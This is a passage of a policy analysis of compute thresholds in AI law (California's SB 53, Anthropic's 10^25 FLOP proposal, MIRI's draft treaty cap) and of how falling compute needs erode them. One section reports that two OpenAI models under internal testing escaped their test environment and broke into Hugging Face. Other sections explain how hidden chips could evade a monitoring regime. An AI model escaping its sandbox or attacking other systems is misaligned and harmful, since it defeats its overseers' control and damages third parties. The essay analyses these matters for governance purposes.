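Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would have multiplied the number of covered models by 15 in 2025, but would only about double it by the end of 2028, if the forecast is right. Errors in measuring compute also affect the forecast fairly little. If every estimate behind it were three times too high, correcting them would have the same effect as raising the threshold about halfway from 10^25 to 10^26 on a logarithmic scale. This would reduce the 2028 count by a factor of about 1.5, assuming that the count falls steadily between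 the two thresholds.

A bigger risk to the forecast is that leading developers might stop making their training runs larger. GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 FLOP. If others do the same, fewer models than expected will pass the higher threshold, while the models below it become more capable.

Epoch AI concluded from a similar projection that regulators would have to cope with a large number of covered models or raise the threshold over time. Heim and Koessler agree that a fixed threshold becomes more burdensome as cheaper computing brings smaller companies above it. But they also see a reason to lower the threshold, because better algorithms let developers build the same capability with less compute, which could leave dangerous models uncovered.

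### The Hugging Face hack

A law with a compute threshold can miss an incident, as happened in July 2026, although people disagree about why. That month, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of this triggered the Californian law and that OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. The state said that the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

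Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blames the law's reliance on 10^26 FLOP, IT之家 reports. OpenAI has instead proposed that the law cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and that it require developers to monitor them for behavior that could breach another party's security and expose its confidential information.

These explanations call for different amendments. A lower threshold would have brought the two models within the law's scope if they were below 10^26 FLOP, but it would have made no difference if the problem was that they were unreleased or that the law defines a reportable incident too narrowly. Both explanations may be partly right, and a legislature could adopt both amendments.

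### Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold

According to McCandlish, Anthropic regarded 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* proposed a lower figure. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the same conditions and adds that the government should have legal authority to block or deter the release of models that pose catastrophic risks.

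Covered developers would have to publish a safety framework, report on their models' risks every six months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They would also need at least one independent evaluator to examine their models and risk assessments.

At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research and development could pay for about 70 such runs. The compute condition therefore excludes few large AI companies, and an error of a factor of 3 would rarely change whether the rules apply to them. The condition mainly excludes big companies that use AI heavily but don't train large models.

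The proposal thus comes close to regulating companies instead of models, one of the options that Epoch AI and its coauthors at Google DeepMind suggested because training compute was becoming a worse proxy for capability. Developers can't escape a company-level rule by training their next model more efficiently. But such a rule does less about small, efficient developers. A run like DeepSeek-V3's, which cost $5.6 million by DeepSeek's own account, would fall below 10^25 FLOP, and a young company could train something much larger before reaching either financial limit.

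Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall. It wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

California's government has gone further, proposing baseline standards for all AI companies, mandatory independent testing and the power to cap AI systems that design their own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

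### Thresholds as a first filter

Training compute is a bad measure of danger. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP probably covers GPT-4.5 but probably misses GPT-5, although GPT-5 scored 13 points higher. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, a larger factor than most errors in measuring the compute itself.

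They accept this in their argument for thresholds. A regulator has to decide which models to examine closely before anyone has tested them, when most alternatives to compute are unavailable. Nobody can count a model's users before its release or evaluate its abilities before its training, but compute can be estimated from the developer's plans and checked afterwards. Compute is also expensive, so a threshold puts most of the burden on companies that can afford it. And a developer who evades a threshold just by using less compute usually gets a weaker model.

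In Heim and Koessler's scheme, crossing the threshold should lead to notification and evaluation, and the evaluation should determine which safeguards the model needs. A regulator may require precautions from the start but should drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary. A false alarm then means some extra testing and paperwork for the developer, while a missed model may get no scrutiny at all. Because missing a model is much worse than a false alarm, it makes sense to set the threshold well below the level at which anyone expects danger.

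SB 53 fits this reasoning because its purpose is largely to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

Even a good filter becomes less effective over time. Suppose a worrying ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If the required compute falls sixfold a year, another developer can reproduce the ability with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 15 months. If it falls 60-fold a year, this takes less than seven months. Anthropic's tenfold reduction would therefore delay the problem by roughly one year, and yearly reviews could come too late to catch developers who reproduce the ability.

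Epoch AI and its coauthors doubt that regular updates are enough, because developers keep shifting compute into work that the usual total leaves out, such as distillation. Updates might be enough if better algorithms were the only change.

### Caps in a proposed international agreement

An international agreement that bans large training runs requires a more accurate calculation than a filter does, because the cap is meant to prevent the model from being trained at all, which leaves no later evaluation to correct a mistake.

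MIRI published a draft of such an agreement in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, so the draft sets the cap far below the largest existing runs. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the compute the draft would allow.

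The two numbers fit together. Sixteen H100s running for a year at 40% utilization perform

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

so an unmonitored cluster of the largest permitted size would need five years to reach the training cap. This margin is large enough to absorb an error of a factor of 3 in speed or utilization.

It doesn't protect against uncounted chips. About 320 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, and they make up only one in every 60,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. At 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, based on OpenAI's figures, they would need about 350 kilowatts, far too little to stand out in satellite images the way Horinger does. ChinaTalk's lowest plausible figure for the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 is about 600 times as many as those 320.

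An error in the chip count that would hardly affect a comparison between the United States and China can therefore make a low cap fail. Inspectors would have to find almost all the chips, including those that sellers and buyers hid before the agreement began.

### How falling compute needs erode a cap

A cap stays fixed while the compute needed for a given capability falls. The table shows how long it would take for smaller runs to reach a capability that now requires 10^26 FLOP.

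| Yearly fall in required compute | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 16 H100s running for a year are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 16-fold | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Mistakes about the starting point shorten the time the cap works by less than mistakes about the rate do. If the capability takes a third as much compute as negotiators believed, the cap fails seven months earlier at the sixfold rate, or a year earlier at the threefold rate. If the rate is 60-fold rather than threefold, the cap fails three to four years earlier for the smaller runs.

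All these rates come from a period of open competition, when companies spent billions of dollars on experiments. An agreement that limited large experiments would probably slow the search for better methods. Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest that small runs gain less from new methods than large ones do. But anyone starting from a downloadable model would need compute only for further training, and could be ready much sooner than the table implies.

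MIRI's draft tries to slow the erosion by restricting research into more efficient training. Plan A, the proposal that backslashN criticized, does nearly the opposite by having developers publish their advances. Publication gives a secret project better methods and also saves it compute. Leading companies use most of their research compute to find out what works, so a project that can read the results needs little beyond the chips for its final training run.

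A limit on pretraining loss would avoid some of this, because a more efficient method lowers the loss and brings the developer to the limit sooner. OpenAI's Pachocki suggested that each company should stop at agreed limits until it reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. Kaplan welcomed shared measures for pacing development but thinks loss has drawbacks that a complete system would have to mitigate. One difficulty is that measuring loss requires access to the model, whereas inspectors can count chips from outside a company. A secret project would be unlikely to grant that access, so loss limits suit developers who are willing to cooperate.

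### The debate in December 2026

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models had taken no more than 10^26 FLOP to train started an argument over whether agreements that rely on verifying compute could still work. backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for most such proposals and wondered whether unmonitored clusters might already be large enough to be dangerous.

Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and that the strongest models may be exceptions. He supposed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then cut the compute needed by a factor of three. On those assumptions, matching Fable 5.0 would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more.

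Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, took a middle position and argued that secret projects would be easier than Plan A had assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long. The commenter saw two possible reasons: frontier models need less compute than people thought, and better algorithms are easier to find. The second would do more harm to Plan A, because the erosion would go faster as well as start sooner, and developers would have to share every advance.

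Nesov's numbers are guesses, but they show why the disclosure alone doesn't refute the case for monitoring. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. The chips would draw around 35 megawatts and cost almost $1 billion at $30,000 each. A government might hide such a cluster, but few others could.

How long that remains true depends on how fast the required compute falls. If it falls sixfold a year, 1,000 H100s would be enough after about two years, and if it falls 60-fold a year, after about ten months. A pause that relied on watching only the large clusters would have to end by then, or the inspectors would have to start looking for much smaller ones.
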